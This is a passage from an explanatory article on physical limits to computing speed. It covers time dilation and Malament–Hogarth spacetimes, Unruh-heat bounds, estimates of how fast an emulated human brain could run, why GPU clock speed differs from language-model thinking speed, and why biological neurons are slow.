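| 10 years | 17 | 2.5 |
| 20 years | 1,470 | 17 |

Fuel is the practical obstacle. A ship with a perfect engine, which turned all its fuel into a beam of light, would have to leave with a mass of about 30,000 tonnes for every tonne that returned after ten years of thrust. This ratio grows exponentially with the time spent under thrust. Aaronson points out that an exponentially large fuel tank would also defeat the purpose, because fuel in its far parts would take exponentially long to affect the ship.

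Flying in a circle would keep the user near home, but the advantage would not grow with time. Borsten and Kim's formula for circular motion gives a radius of about 280 light-years for a 17-fold advantage at Earth gravity. One lap would take a century on the user's clock.

Gravity also slows clocks, so the user could instead wait near a black hole. To gain an exponentially large advantage, they would have to go exponentially close to the horizon, and escaping would take exponentially more energy. Moving the computer out of Earth's gravity would make its clock run only about 7 parts in 10 billion faster than one on the ground.

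### Receiving the result of an endless computation

These journeys produce large but finite advantages. *Supertask Computation* describes a rocket that accelerates so that a finite time on board corresponds to an infinite time on Earth, but its acceleration would have to increase without limit. General relativity seems to offer another way to gain an infinite advantage. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, named after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth, a computer can run forever along a path that lies entirely in the past of a single event. A user can reach that event in a finite time and receive any signal the computer has sent.

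The computer could, for example, test Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It would check every such number and send a signal only if it found a counterexample. A user who reached the event without receiving a signal would know that the conjecture is true.

One Malament–Hogarth spacetime is anti-de Sitter space, the empty universe of general relativity with a negative cosmological constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two objections to using it. The computer's path requires infinite total acceleration, and so infinite fuel. The spacetime also amplifies the computer's signals more and more, until the slightest thermal noise drowns out the message. In addition, the accelerating expansion of our universe suggests that its cosmological constant is positive.

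Rotating black holes look more promising, since they probably exist. *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (Etesi and Németi, 2002) describes a scheme in which the computer orbits the hole while the user falls in. A rotating hole has an inner horizon as well as an outer one. The user reaches the inner horizon in a finite time, and by then has received every signal the computer sends, however late. Both move freely, so neither needs fuel to stay on course. A non-rotating hole would not work, because the user would hit the singularity at its centre before the late signals arrived.

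The black hole also amplifies incoming light, which might kill the user at the inner horizon. Etesi and Németi reply that a yes-or-no answer needs only one brief signal, so the signal's energy stays finite. They also cite a calculation that tidal forces would stretch the user by less than one part in 10^55 if the black hole had ten million solar masses and was a million years old.

They deliberately limit their defence to classical general relativity and acknowledge that quantum effects might defeat the scheme. Signals from later and later times arrive closer and closer together, so the user would eventually have to resolve intervals shorter than the Planck time. The black hole also evaporates. At ten million solar masses this takes about 10^88 years, which is still finite.

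The computer would also need unlimited energy and memory. *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) argues that the accelerating expansion of the universe may rule this out. Every Malament–Hogarth spacetime also contains a kind of "naked singularity" at which determinism breaks down, and Roger Penrose conjectured that no physically reasonable universe has any. The conjecture remains disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats whether such computations are possible in our universe as an open question.

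### How heat limits the advantage

Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects prevent the infinite advantage in each of the main examples.

1. By the formula for steady acceleration, the natural logarithm of α is never more than *aτ*/2*c*. On long journeys it comes close to this value, so a user who could bear any acceleration could have any advantage.
2. An accelerating user finds that empty space is warm. This is the Unruh effect, and the temperature is *T* = ħ*a*/(2π*ck*_B).
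3. A user who can survive temperatures only up to *T* can therefore accelerate at no more than 2π*ck*_B*T*/ħ.
4. Substituting this into the first line gives

(ln α)/*τ* ≤ π*k*_B*T*/ħ.

The advantage can still grow exponentially, but the exponent grows at a limited rate. The bound has the same form as the Bekenstein bound, with the advantage replacing the number of memory states and the user's time replacing the computer's size.

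The heat limit is very loose in practice. At Earth gravity the Unruh temperature is only 4 × 10^-20 kelvin, so a user would have to accelerate 7.5 × 10^21 times harder to warm empty space to 300 kelvin. At that acceleration, the limit would let the advantage multiply by *e* (about 2.7) about 10^14 times per second. The acceleration would crush any user long before the heat mattered. The heat limit rules out an infinite advantage in a finite time, but fuel and the strength of materials set much lower limits.

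In other spacetimes, different effects limit the advantage. If space closed on itself like the surface of a cylinder, a user could coast around it and return without accelerating, and so without Unruh radiation. But the Casimir effect gives the vacuum in such a space a small energy, which a fast-moving user encounters as a flow of momentum. The advantage can grow only as the square root of the momentum the user can withstand, and it does not increase with the length of the trip.

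In anti-de Sitter space, the computer is the one at risk, because it is exposed to a constant temperature along its endless path. Particles energetic enough to destroy it are extremely rare at that temperature, but over an infinite time it will almost certainly meet one. Its expected lifetime grows exponentially with the ratio of the energy it can survive to the temperature. This again limits the logarithm of the advantage per unit of the user's time to a multiple of that energy.

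For the rotating black hole, Borsten and Kim prevent evaporation by surrounding it with radiation at the same temperature as its Hawking radiation. The computer sits in this warm radiation and eventually fails, so the advantage is finite. A user who dived in fast enough could still exceed the bound once. To exceed it on average over a long time, they would have to cross the inner horizon, emerge in another universe and repeat the process. Under the "no-transmission principle" proposed by Netta Engelhardt and Gary Horowitz, the inner horizon would burn up anyone who tried to cross it.

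The flat-space result follows from standard quantum field theory, but the black-hole result depends on this proposed principle and on other conjectures about quantum gravity. Borsten and Kim examine spacetimes one at a time, so they do not prove that every possible spacetime obeys the bound.

### Minds that can travel as signals

Borsten and Kim assume that the user has a body, and they explicitly exclude an observer made purely of information. If a machine could read out everything that makes up a person's mind, it could transmit that information at the speed of light. A relay 500 light-years away could send it back, and the mind would return 1,000 years after it left without having experienced any time. If the mind depends on quantum states that no machine can copy, quantum teleportation could in principle transmit it instead.

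A simulated mind is this kind of observer, and it doesn't need the relay. Its operators can save its state, stop the program and restart it when the answer is ready. The mind then experiences none of the wait, without needing a rocket or black hole or being exposed to Unruh radiation.

### Whose clock measures the speed-up

Pausing and time dilation both shorten the wait for a result, but neither makes a mind think faster. Suppose an emulation runs on Earth at a speed-up factor of 1,000 while a user makes the ten-year journey with an advantage of 17. The emulation experiences 17,000 subjective seconds for each second on the user's clock, but still only 1,000 for each second on a clock next to its processors. The limits from energy, signal delay and heat apply to the hardware's own time, so the journey does not relax them.

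Putting the emulation on the rocket would be worse. It would still think at its usual rate by the rocket's clock, but an average of 17 seconds would pass on Earth for every second on board. Aaronson notes that someone who wants more time to reply in a conversation would have to put the other person on the rocket.

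## How fast an emulated human brain could run

Relativity cannot make an emulation think faster as measured by a clock beside its processors, so its top speed depends on how quickly the hardware's parts switch, how far signals travel between them and how much heat each step releases. For molecular-scale hardware, a simple calculation gives a speed-up factor of about 10^8. Other defensible assumptions lower this to a few thousand.

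### How fast real materials switch

The fastest desktop processors run at about 6 gigahertz, or six billion clock cycles per second. Intel (2024) announced a chip that reaches 6.2 gigahertz as sold. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*, AMD's desktop chips have topped out at 5.7 gigahertz since 2022. Enthusiasts reach higher speeds with extreme cooling. PC Gamer's *Overclockers squeeze a record-topping 9.2 GHz out of a 14900KF* reports a processor record of 9.206 gigahertz. Khullar (2026), in *AMD's Radeon RX 9060 XT sets new GPU frequency world record*, reports a graphics chip record of 4.837 gigahertz under liquid nitrogen. Each record beat the previous one by only about 1%.

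A single transistor can switch much faster than a chip's clock runs, because each clock cycle must be long enough for a signal to pass through a chain of transistors. Hanson's *Scales* cites circuits that switch in 1.5 picoseconds. *Multi-petahertz electron interference in Cr:Al2O3 solid-state material* puts the limit for conventional transistors in the terahertz range, around 10^12 switchings per second, because the material takes time to respond to the electric field that controls it.

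Light can control a current about a thousand times faster. In *The speed limit of optoelectronics* (2022), Ossiander, Golyari and colleagues measured how fast this control can become in lithium fluoride, an insulator whose electrons need 13.6 electronvolts to become mobile. An ultraviolet pulse lasting about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) freed some electrons, and the electric field of a second, visible pulse pushed them sideways. Electrodes on the crystal detected the resulting current. With moderate fields, the current followed the light wave accurately. Stronger fields pushed some electrons into a higher energy band, where they moved in the opposite direction and distorted the signal.

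This sets a limit because a short pulse necessarily contains a wide range of energies, and the freed electrons inherit that range. To keep them out of the higher band, the range has to fit into the lower half of the first one. Ossiander and colleagues express this as

(switching time) × (half the width of the first band) > 3.66 electronvolt-femtoseconds.

The first band in lithium fluoride is 6.2 electronvolts wide, so the shortest switching time is 1.2 femtoseconds. The measured time was about 1.4 femtoseconds. The study concludes that electronics of this kind could work at up to 1 petahertz, or 10^15 cycles per second.

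*Light-induced quantum tunnelling current in graphene* (Sennary, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher rate. Laser pulses drove a current between graphene and silicon that fell from 29 nanoamperes to less than 1 in 0.63 femtoseconds, which corresponds to 1.6 petahertz. The current detector takes milliseconds to respond, so the team inferred this timing by varying the delay between two pulses. They estimate that interference between the two beams may account for about a tenth of the signal. They also used the device as several simple logic gates, but most of these did not run at petahertz rates, since they relied on switching the laser or a voltage on and off.

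Building a fast computer takes much more than a fast switch. Bechhofer, Ritzkowsky and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compact Circuit Models for Nanoantenna-Based Lightwave Electronics* that petahertz computing would need multi-step logic, memory and data transfer, and that engineers have lacked the tools to simulate circuits large enough to provide them. In their simulations, signals travel along gold nanowires at 35% of the speed of light, or about 100 nanometres per femtosecond.

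Molecular switches have a similar top speed for a different reason. Sandberg notes that above about 10^15 transitions per second, the switching energy exceeds the energy of the chemical bonds and the device starts to break up. The quantum speed limit gives nearly the same figure. A diamond bond holds about 6 × 10^-19 joules, and a system with that much energy needs at least 3 × 10^-16 seconds to reach an orthogonal state. Signal delay is a much looser limit, since Sandberg calculates that neighbouring atoms in diamond could exchange signals every 1.2 × 10^-18 seconds.

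Faster switches would need stronger bonds, such as those inside atomic nuclei. Reactions between nuclear particles have a natural timescale of about 4 × 10^-24 seconds, which Sandberg takes as the switching time of a nuclear switch. This may be too optimistic, because he puts nuclear bond energies at about 10^-12 joules, and the quantum speed limit for that energy implies a minimum switching time of 1.7 × 10^-22 seconds, about 40 times longer. It is also unclear whether dense nuclear matter can hold stable structures. The bulk of a neutron star is probably a superfluid, which would store information poorly.

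| Technology | Shortest step | Distance light travels in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop processor as sold | 160 picoseconds | 5 centimetres |
| Overclocked processor | 110 picoseconds | 3 centimetres |
| Single fast transistor | 1.5 picoseconds | 0.4 millimetres |
| Light-driven current in a solid | about 1 femtosecond | 300 nanometres |
| Molecular switch | about 1 femtosecond | 300 nanometres |
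| Nuclear switch (speculative) | 4 × 10^-24 seconds | less than the width of a proton |

The last column shows why switching speed alone does not determine how fast a mind could run. In one femtosecond, light can reach only about 20 billion of the atoms around a switch in diamond. A human brain has up to about 10^15 synapses, so even if each atom represented one synapse, most would be too far away to affect the next step.

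### A worked estimate

The calculation below assumes molecular hardware that nobody has built, and a program that represents every synapse but nothing smaller.

1. The brain has 10^15 synapses, and each needs a million atoms of hardware, including its share of the logic and wiring. This is generous for memory. Sandberg cites a design that stores a bit in about ten atoms, which would allow 100,000 bits per synapse.
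2. The machine therefore contains 10^21 atoms. Arranged as a cube, it is ten million atoms wide. At 0.2 nanometres per atom, that is 2 millimetres.
3. Light crosses 2 millimetres in 6.7 picoseconds.
4. The program advances the brain in steps of one simulated millisecond, and a signal must be able to cross the whole machine once per step. If signalling took up all the time, the speed-up factor would be 10^-3/(6.7 × 10^-12), or 1.5 × 10^8.
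5. Each step also takes some computing. If it needs 3,000 switchings in sequence, at one femtosecond each, that adds 3 picoseconds. A step then takes about 10 picoseconds, and the speed-up factor is 10^8.

The same calculation as a formula is

*S* = *θ*/(*L*/*v* + *nτ*),

where *θ* is the simulated time per step, *L* the width of the machine, *v* the signal speed, *n* the number of switchings in sequence per step and *τ* the time each one takes. At a factor of 10^8, a subjective year lasts a third of a second and an 80-year life takes 25 seconds.

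The requirement in the fourth line is stricter than necessary. According to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, signal delays in the human brain range from a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds. An emulation that reproduces these delays can let long-distance signals arrive many steps after they are sent, as they do in the brain. Only neighbouring parts then have to exchange results at every step, so the 3 picoseconds of computing time become the main limit. That would raise the speed-up factor to about 3 × 10^8.

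The energy that the quantum speed limit requires is no obstacle here, because the limit on molecular switches already accounts for it. Removing the heat that the computation produces is harder.

### What the heat does to the estimate

Suppose each synapse handles an average of one signal per subjective second. At a speed-up factor of 10^8, the machine processes 10^23 synaptic events per second of outside time. If each event erases one bit at the room-temperature Landauer limit of 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, the cube releases about 300 watts of heat.

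One erased bit per event is a very low figure. A conventional program might update every synapse at every simulated millisecond, whether or not a signal had arrived, and overwrite one bit each time. That would erase a thousand bits per event and raise the heat output to 300 kilowatts.

The cube has a surface area of a quarter of a square centimetre. At 300 watts, it would have to shed about 1,200 watts per square centimetre, a fifth of what the same area of the Sun's surface emits. At 300 kilowatts, it would have to shed about 200 times as much as the same area of the Sun's surface.

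Pumped water could remove the smaller amount of heat. Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of a city of emulations. If they also filled half of this machine, the cube would grow to 2.5 millimetres on a side. To remove 300 watts while warming by 70 degrees, water would have to flow through the pipes at about 30 centimetres per second. To remove 300 kilowatts, it would have to flow at about 300 metres per second, close to the speed of sound in air, which is hard to imagine in pipes that fine.

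Designers who wanted to erase a thousand bits per event would lose much less speed by spreading the parts out than by running the 2-millimetre cube a thousand times slower. If the cube is ten times wider, signals take ten times as long to cross it, which reduces the heat it produces by nearly the same factor. Its surface also grows a hundredfold, so each square centimetre has to shed nearly a thousand times less heat. A cube 2 centimetres wide could erase a thousand bits per event at a speed-up factor of 1.4 × 10^7, releasing 41 kilowatts at about 1,700 watts per square centimetre. Heat therefore lowers the estimated speed-up from 10^8 to roughly 10^7, provided the wider spacing leaves enough room for coolant.

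Correcting errors adds little to this. Heat has around a 3 × 10^-11 chance of displacing a bit in a memory held in place by molecular bonds, by the earlier estimate. If each of the 10^26 bit operations per second failed that often, there would be 3 × 10^15 errors per second. Even if correcting each error meant erasing 40 bits, the corrections would release less than a milliwatt of heat. Thermal errors therefore don't prevent the machine from being lossless at this speed, though manufacturing faults and radiation could add many more errors.

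### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes the assumptions one or two at a time. Unless otherwise noted, the machine has a million atoms per synapse, its signals travel at the speed of light, and each step simulates one millisecond and uses 3,000 switchings of one femtosecond each. The last column assumes that each synaptic event erases one bit.

| Change | Width | Time per step | Speed-up factor | Heat |
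|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 mm | 10 ps | 10^8 | 300 W |
| 1,000 atoms per synapse | 0.2 mm | 3.7 ps | 2.7 × 10^8 | 800 W |
| A billion atoms per synapse | 2 cm | 70 ps | 1.4 × 10^7 | 41 W |
| Signals at 30% of light speed | 2 mm | 25 ps | 4 × 10^7 | 110 W |
| Signals at 3% of light speed | 2 mm | 225 ps | 4.4 × 10^6 | 13 W |
| Steps of 0.1 simulated milliseconds | 2 mm | 10 ps | 10^7 | 30 W |
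| 300,000 switchings per step | 2 mm | 310 ps | 3.3 × 10^6 | 9 W |
| Switches that take a picosecond | 2 mm | 3 ns | 330,000 | 1 W |
| A 6.2-gigahertz clock | 2 mm | 480 ns | 2,000 | 6 mW |
| A billion atoms per synapse and steps of a simulated microsecond | 2 cm | 70 ps | 14,000 | 0.04 W |

The two slower signal speeds are the ends of the range that *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives for electric waves in semiconductor materials. Light in glass fibres travels at over 60% of its speed in a vacuum, but converting signals between electricity and light wastes power and produces heat, which is this machine's tightest constraint.

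The number of atoms has little effect on the speed-up. A million times as many atoms make the cube only a hundred times wider and reduce the speed-up by a factor of about 20. The time step matters much more, since a step ten times shorter makes the mind ten times slower.

The time step depends on how much detail an emulation needs, which is a question for neuroscience. If tracking when neurons fire is enough, a one-millisecond step may do. If the chemistry inside each synapse matters, the program needs shorter steps and more hardware per synapse, as in the last row. That row understates the heat, because a more detailed program would probably erase far more than one bit per event.

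At the extreme, a program might have to follow every atom in the brain. Atoms move appreciably within femtoseconds, so each step could cover only about one simulated femtosecond. If each step took 3,000 switchings of a femtosecond each, simulating one second of the brain's activity would take 50 minutes. A machine built from molecules cannot easily simulate other molecules faster than they move, so an emulation can run faster than a brain only by leaving out most of what the brain's atoms are doing.

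The row for a 6.2-gigahertz clock comes closest to existing technology, although no current chip fits a synapse into a million atoms. The row's heat figure is far too low for real transistors. If each synaptic event took a thousand transistor operations at 10^-16 joules each, the emulation would use 100 watts at human speed and about 200 kilowatts at 2,000 times that speed. The hardware could be much larger than 2 millimetres without slowing the emulation much, because light travels 145 metres in 480 nanoseconds.

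### Published estimates

Because the brain does so much in parallel, the cost of running an emulation should rise roughly in proportion to its speed over a wide range. Hanson calls the highest speed in that range, beyond which cost rises faster than speed, the "top cheap" speed, and he estimates it in two ways.

The first compares signal speeds. Signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times faster than in nerve fibres. If signal delay is the main limit and the emulation's hardware is as large as a brain, this ratio is the maximum speed-up. Smaller hardware would raise the maximum in proportion. The 2-millimetre cube is about 75 times narrower than a brain, and its signals travel three million times faster than those in a 100-metre-per-second nerve fibre. Multiplying these two factors gives a speed-up of 2 × 10^8, close to the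 result of the worked estimate.

Hanson's second method compares the time a real neuron takes to react with the time a computer would need to compute the reaction. A real neuron usually seems to take at least 20 milliseconds. Circuits that switch in 1.5 picoseconds are about 10 billion times faster, so a program that needed 10,000 of their cycles to compute one firing would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson considers this feasible, since quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles, but adds that the cost of energy and cooling could lower the top cheap speed. His estimate uses the switching time of the fastest individual circuits; on a whole processor with a 6.2-gigahertz clock, the same 10,000 cycles would give a speed-up factor of about 12,000.

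The range of speeds over which an emulation's cost is proportional to its speed also has a lower end. Slowing an emulation does not reduce the memory it needs, so it saves little once memory is the main expense. AI Impacts reports that Hanson put the slowest worthwhile speed between 10^-14 and 10^-6 of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10^-10. A mind running at that middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

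In *Superintelligence*, excerpted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times per second, with a 2-gigahertz processor, which runs ten million times faster. He also compares nerve fibres with optical links, which carry signals about two million times faster according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*.

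Neither ratio measures how much faster an emulated mind would run. One clock cycle does much less than one firing of a neuron, which combines signals from perhaps a thousand other neurons. If simulating a firing takes 10,000 cycles, as in Hanson's example, Bostrom's ratio of ten million falls to a thousand.

Bostrom also observes that, because neurons are slow, nothing the brain does in under a second can involve much more than about a hundred operations in sequence. If each operation takes 10,000 cycles, a subjective second needs a million cycles in sequence, and a 6.2-gigahertz processor could in principle run the mind 6,200 times faster than a brain. This estimate agrees with the table to within a factor of about three, though it assumes enough parallel hardware to keep every simulated neuron up to date.

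In his 2018 review, Sandberg estimates that current computers are about five orders of magnitude below the hard limits on switching, leaving aside the possibility of nuclear matter. He does not give a speed-up factor for emulations, but multiplying the 2,000-fold speed-up from a 6.2-gigahertz clock by 100,000 gives 2 × 10^8.

| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, signals | half of light speed with nerve fibres | 1 million to 300 million |
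| Hanson, neuron response | 10,000 fast circuit cycles with 20 milliseconds | 1 million |
| AI Impacts (Bostrom), parts | processor cycles with neuron firings | 10 million |
| Sandberg, switching | molecular limit with current computers | 100,000 |
| Worked estimate | 10-picosecond steps with simulated milliseconds | 100 million |

Most of these estimates divide the speed of some electronic part by the speed of a neuron, so they don't independently confirm one another. They differ mainly in how much work they assign to each simulated step. Hanson's figure of a million is the most useful published one for an actual emulation because it includes an explicit allowance for that work, although the allowance, 10,000 cycles, is a guess.

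### Why clock speed is not thinking speed

A language model's useful speed can be far lower than the clock speed of its hardware. Language models run on graphics processors with clocks of a gigahertz or more, but this does not mean that they think millions of times faster than people. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why, using the example of the A100, an older Nvidia chip with a 1.41-gigahertz clock.

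1. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest store of fast memory takes about 30 clock cycles, and fetching it from the next store takes 200 to 350.
2. The basic operation of a language model is multiplying large grids of numbers. Because of these and other delays, even the smallest such multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 cycles.
3. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, or 140,000 cycles.
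4. A model might have 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to wait for earlier results. Together they take 20 milliseconds.
5. At the end of all this, the model has produced one token, a word or part of a word. The next token depends on it, so the model produces at most about 50 tokens per second.

Each token therefore takes 28 million clock cycles. The figure of 50 tokens per second applies to that generation of hardware, not to the models of 2026. But even at 1,000 tokens per second, a chip with the same clock speed would spend 1.4 million cycles on each token.

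More chips can serve more users at once, but a single line of text still has to wait for each token in turn.

The comparison also depends on the task. One participant in the discussion below the essay estimates that 50 tokens per second is about 20 words per second, while a person typing quickly produces perhaps one. The same kind of hardware multiplies 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person. Neither ratio is the speed-up factor of a mind. An emulation's program sets the conversion between hardware speed and subjective speed by specifying how many steps make up a subjective second.

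Another participant, an engineer who works on AI chips, argues that specialised hardware could close most of the gap. Today's chips reuse circuits for different parts of a model. With an unlimited budget, a chip designer could give every connection its own multiplier, so a new input could enter each layer on every clock cycle. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, a later Nvidia chip. The engineer estimates that at the H100's clock speed, such hardware could run one to two million times faster than a brain whose synapses work at 1 to 2 kilohertz.

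The reply was that the speed of light would limit how fast the emulation could run. A single chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, about one for each synapse in a brain, would cover roughly two square kilometres. Signals could cross a kilometre at most 300,000 times per second, only 300 times the brain's rate. The engineer answered that instead of building one giant chip, designers would divide the work among thousands of smaller ones, connected by optical fibres, so that most signals stayed local.

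That helps, but each layer still can't start until it has the previous layer's results, and the total length of the path sets a minimum delay. The worked estimate fits a similar number of elements into 2 millimetres instead of a kilometre. Most of its advantage comes from this smaller size, which depends on three-dimensional molecular hardware and a way to cool it.

The engineer also doubts that anyone would want a million-fold speed-up soon, because operators can earn more from the same silicon and power by running slower systems that share hardware. The cost of giving every connection its own circuit may therefore keep emulations well below the speeds that physics allows.

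### The slow outside world

A fast mind still has to deal with surroundings that run at their usual pace. For a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a falling teacup takes 75 subjective minutes to reach the floor, and at 10^8 times human speed it would take over a year. The mind can avoid some of this waiting by living in a virtual world that runs as fast as it does, but not when it needs to learn something about the real world.

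The first difficulty for a fast emulation would be its senses. The world is "dim and noisy" to fast sensors, as Sandberg puts it, because light arrives as separate photons and a faster camera catches fewer of them in each frame. Suppose one pixel collects 10,000 photons in a fiftieth of a second. Their random arrival makes the measured brightness uncertain by about 1%. If a mind ran 10,000 times faster and took the same number of frames per subjective second, each pixel would collect an average of one photon per frame, and the image would be almost pure noise. To see as clearly, the mind would need light 10,000 times brighter, or would have to add up many frames and accept a slower view.

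Moving things is slower still. A command has to reach the machine that carries it out, the machine has to respond, and a signal reporting the result has to come back. Sandberg notes that the response time of many physical systems grows in proportion to their size. A push at one end of a solid object travels to the other end at the speed of sound in the material. In diamond, where sound travels at about 17 kilometres per second, a push takes 59 microseconds to pass along an arm one metre long. A mind running at 10^8 times human speed would experience that delay as more than an hour and a half.

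A smaller body responds sooner, so Hanson's rule is that a body should shrink in proportion to its mind's speed. A mind running a million times faster than a human would suit a body about 1.7 micrometres tall, the size of a bacterium. At 10^8 times human speed, the body would be 17 nanometres tall, smaller than most viruses and far too small to hold the mind's hardware.

Experiments often cannot be shortened. Some bacteria take 20 minutes to divide, and a mind running at 10^8 times human speed would wait 3,800 subjective years for one division. A medical trial that follows patients for a year would still take a year. The mind could use the time to plan better experiments, run many of them at once or replace some with simulations, but the accuracy of the simulations would be limited by the knowledge used to build them.

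In the passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes, Bostrom also writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed would give it about four and a half years of subjective time, which is enough for a thesis in mathematics or philosophy, but a biology thesis would still take as long as its slowest experiment.

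Other people can hold up a fast mind in the same way, since the slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation. Faster thought does not always allow faster decisions either. Sandberg argues that in a world of fast computing, slow information is more likely to delay a decision than slow computation. A mind can save time by acting before the evidence arrives, but it is then more likely to be wrong. Sandberg also argues that software's internal faults show up sooner when it runs faster, but faults that depend on users or the environment appear only as quickly as the outside world triggers them.

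Amdahl's law applies to a whole project if we treat the time spent waiting for the outside world as the serial part. Suppose a research project takes a human scientist 1,000 days, with 900 days of thinking and 100 of waiting for experiments. An emulation running 1,000 times faster would need 0.9 days for the thinking and finish after 100.9 days. One running 10^8 times faster would do the thinking in less than a second and finish after 100 days, about 22 hours sooner.

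## Why human brains run far below the physical limits

Estimates that an emulation could run thousands or millions of times faster than a person imply that the human brain is slow by the standards of physics. It is slow because neurons signal by moving charged atoms through salt water and by changing the shapes of proteins, and both processes take far longer than the minimum times set by *c*, ħ and *G*.

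### What sets a neuron's pace

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. To send a spike, the neuron opens protein channels in its membrane, and ions (charged atoms) rush through and briefly reverse the voltage. Shifting the voltage across one square micrometre of membrane by 100 millivolts takes about 6,000 ions. An open channel passes roughly ten million ions per second, so one channel would take 0.6 milliseconds and a hundred would take 6 microseconds. Neurons have plenty of channels where they generate spikes, but a spike still lasts about a millisecond, mainly because the channel proteins take that long to open, close and become ready to open again.

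Between spikes, a neuron adds up small inputs from other cells. Its membrane stores charge like a capacitor and leaks like a resistor, so its voltage follows a new input with a delay equal to resistance times capacitance. In a neuron in the cortex, this delay is typically 10 to 20 milliseconds. A cell could halve it by keeping twice as many channels open, but twice as many ions would then leak through, and the pumps that return them would need twice the energy, even at rest.

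Transmitter molecules diffuse across the gap between two cells at a synapse, which is about 20 nanometres wide, in about a microsecond. Most of the synapse's delay of 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds comes before that, while calcium channels open in the sending cell and packets of transmitter fuse with its membrane.

Long fibres add the largest delays. The salt water inside a nerve fibre conducts electricity tens of millions of times worse than copper, so a voltage fades within about a millimetre. Channels along the fibre therefore have to regenerate the spike repeatedly. A thicker fibre has less resistance and carries spikes faster, but it takes up more room. In a bare fibre, speed grows with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed requires 16 times the cross-section.

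Myelin improves this trade-off. The spike regenerates only at small gaps in the wrapping, and speed grows in direct proportion to diameter. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* adds that myelin makes signalling more efficient and protects fibres from interference by neighbouring ones. But other cells must build and maintain the wrapping, and doubling the speed still takes four times the cross-sectional area.

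The corpus callosum would not fit in the head if all its fibres were thick enough to carry spikes at top speed. It contains about 200 million fibres, most of them around a micrometre thick. If each were 20 micrometres thick, the size that carries spikes at 120 metres per second in monkeys, the bundle would be 28 centimetres across, wider than a human head.

### How far each process is from its physical limit

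The table compares each of these processes with the closest matching physical limit. For membrane charging, the limit is the shortest time in which a system could reach an orthogonal state if it had the energy stored on one square micrometre of membrane, which is about 5 × 10^-17 joules.

| Process | In the brain | Physical limit | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging the membrane between spikes | 10 milliseconds | 3 × 10^-18 seconds (quantum speed limit) | 15 |
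| Becoming ready to fire again | 1 millisecond | 10^-15 seconds (fastest molecular switch) | 12 |
| Crossing a synapse | 0.4 milliseconds | 7 × 10^-17 seconds (light crossing the gap) | 13 |
| Signalling along the fastest fibres | 120 metres per second | 3 × 10^8 metres per second (speed of light) | 6 |
| Signalling within the cortex | 5 metres per second | 3 × 10^8 metres per second (speed of light) | 8 |

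Gravity is even less relevant. A brain would have to shrink by a factor of more than 10^25 before it became a black hole.

A machine needs many fast steps to do the work of one slow neuron, so these gaps are not speed-up factors. They do show that the brain's pace depends on chemistry. Temperature provides further evidence, because cooling a neuron by ten degrees slows the opening of its channels roughly threefold but doesn't change *c*, ħ or *G*.

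### The evolutionary case for a maximum

Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve nervous systems, and speed often helps animals catch prey and escape predators. It would be surprising if evolution had missed a large improvement with little downside. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert similarly argues that brains use so much energy that we should presume evolution has strongly optimised their thermodynamic efficiency.

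The brain's parts also seem well matched. A spike in the fastest fibres crosses the brain in about the time a neuron needs to fire, so the brain doesn't waste resources on long waits or needlessly fast fibres. However, the same balance is possible at much higher speeds. Jacob Cannell, whose essay *Brain Efficiency* makes the most detailed case that brains are close to a limit, points out that computers have it too. Their signals travel about ten centimetres per clock cycle, and both the signals and the cycles are about a million times faster than their equivalents in a brain.

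Cannell also cites convergent evolution. Primates, whales and elephants separately evolved very large brains and lifespans of over 40 years. Humans have about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex (the folded outer layer), long-finned pilot whales about 37 billion and elephants about 6 billion. This suggests that large, slow brains suit long-lived mammals. But all three groups inherited the same kind of neuron from a common ancestor, so their similarity is weak evidence about what other materials could do.

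### Cannell's energy argument

Cannell argues that the brain is slow because it is energy-efficient, and that its energy use is close to the minimum for the work it does. He wrote partly in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had estimated that the brain's energy efficiency was about six orders of magnitude below the thermodynamic limit.

1. The Landauer minimum of about 0.02 electronvolts per bit is too low for practical use, because a bit with so little energy is as likely to be wrong as right. An energy of 0.1 electronvolts gives an error rate of about 1%, and reliable operation takes about 1 electronvolt.
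2. A wire works like a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit along. Each tile uses up the energy of one bit. That comes to roughly 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit per millimetre for reliable signals, or 10 with weaker signals and elaborate error correction. If the brain's wires carry an average of 10 bits per second, they need between 0.1 and 1 watt in total.
3. A synapse multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength. Doing this to a precision of 8 bits with analogue signals takes about 100,000 charge carriers, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt across the brain.
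4. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts. He concludes that it is within about an order of magnitude of the minimum for a computer of its size.

Cannell calculates that circuits running at the brain's very low voltages could switch millions of times per second, a thousand times faster than neurons. But power use rises in proportion to speed. An artificial brain that used 10 watts at 1 kilohertz would use 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz. With only 10 watts available, a designer has to choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Cannell argues that the large, slow memory is more useful because a learning machine has to store what it has learned.

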